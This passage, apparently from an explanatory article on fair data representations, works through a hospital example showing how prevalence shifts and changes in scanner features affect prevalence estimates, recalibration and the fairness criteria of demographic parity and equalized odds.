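In the earlier hospital example, the marginal encoder's rates for group 1 were 80% and 35%, and the hospital flagged 53% of the group after the shift. The formula gives (0.53 − 0.35)/0.45 = 40%, the correct prevalence.

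If the features also change, the formula can give a wrong estimate with no sign of the error. When a new scanner reduced the conditional encoder's true positive rate from 80% to 60%, the hospital flagged 36% of group 1. Using the old rates, the formula estimates a prevalence of 27%, but the true figure is still 40%. An owner who wants only demographic parity can avoid this risk by choosing cut-offs that flag equal shares of each group's new records, which doesn't require estimating prevalence. Asiaee and Aryan's tests used constructed shifts.

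### What recalibration can restore

Recalibration replaces outdated probabilities with correct ones for the new population. In the hospital example, when prevalence in group 1 rises from 20% to 40%, the chance that a patient in that group is sick rises from 36% to 60% if the marginal encoder's one-bit output, Z, is 1, and from 7% to 17% if Z is 0. Recalibration can correct both figures.

A hospital that knows each patient's group can also restore either fairness criterion, but only by adding errors:

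- **Demographic parity:** the hospital flags 44% of group 0 and 53% of group 1. To bring group 1 down to 44%, it must ignore a random 17% of that group's patients with Z = 1. The share of sick patients it detects there falls from 80% to 66%.
- **Equalized odds:** one solution is to flag 95% of patients with Z = 1 and a random 20% of those with Z = 0 in group 0. The false positive rate in group 0 then rises from 20% to 35%, matching group 1, while the true positive rate stays at 80%. This is levelling down, since group 1 gains nothing.

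No adjustment based on Z and the group can lower the marginal encoder's error rate in group 1 below 29%, because the encoder gave some healthy patients the same value of Z as sick ones. The original records contain enough information to do better, since the conditional encoder has an error rate of 20% on the same patients. In Jones and colleagues' terms, the marginal encoder's representation is harmful in a way that recalibration cannot fix.

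Recalibrating by group can undo a fairness guarantee. Before the rise in prevalence, Z = 1 from the conditional encoder means a 73% chance of disease in group 0 and 50% in group 1. If the hospital recalibrates the scores and flags everyone above 60%, it detects 80% of sick patients in group 0 and none in group 1. A cut-off on Z itself would have satisfied equalized odds.

Training a new encoder that preserves the missing distinctions requires the original records, which an owner may have kept but a vendor who received only Z does not have.
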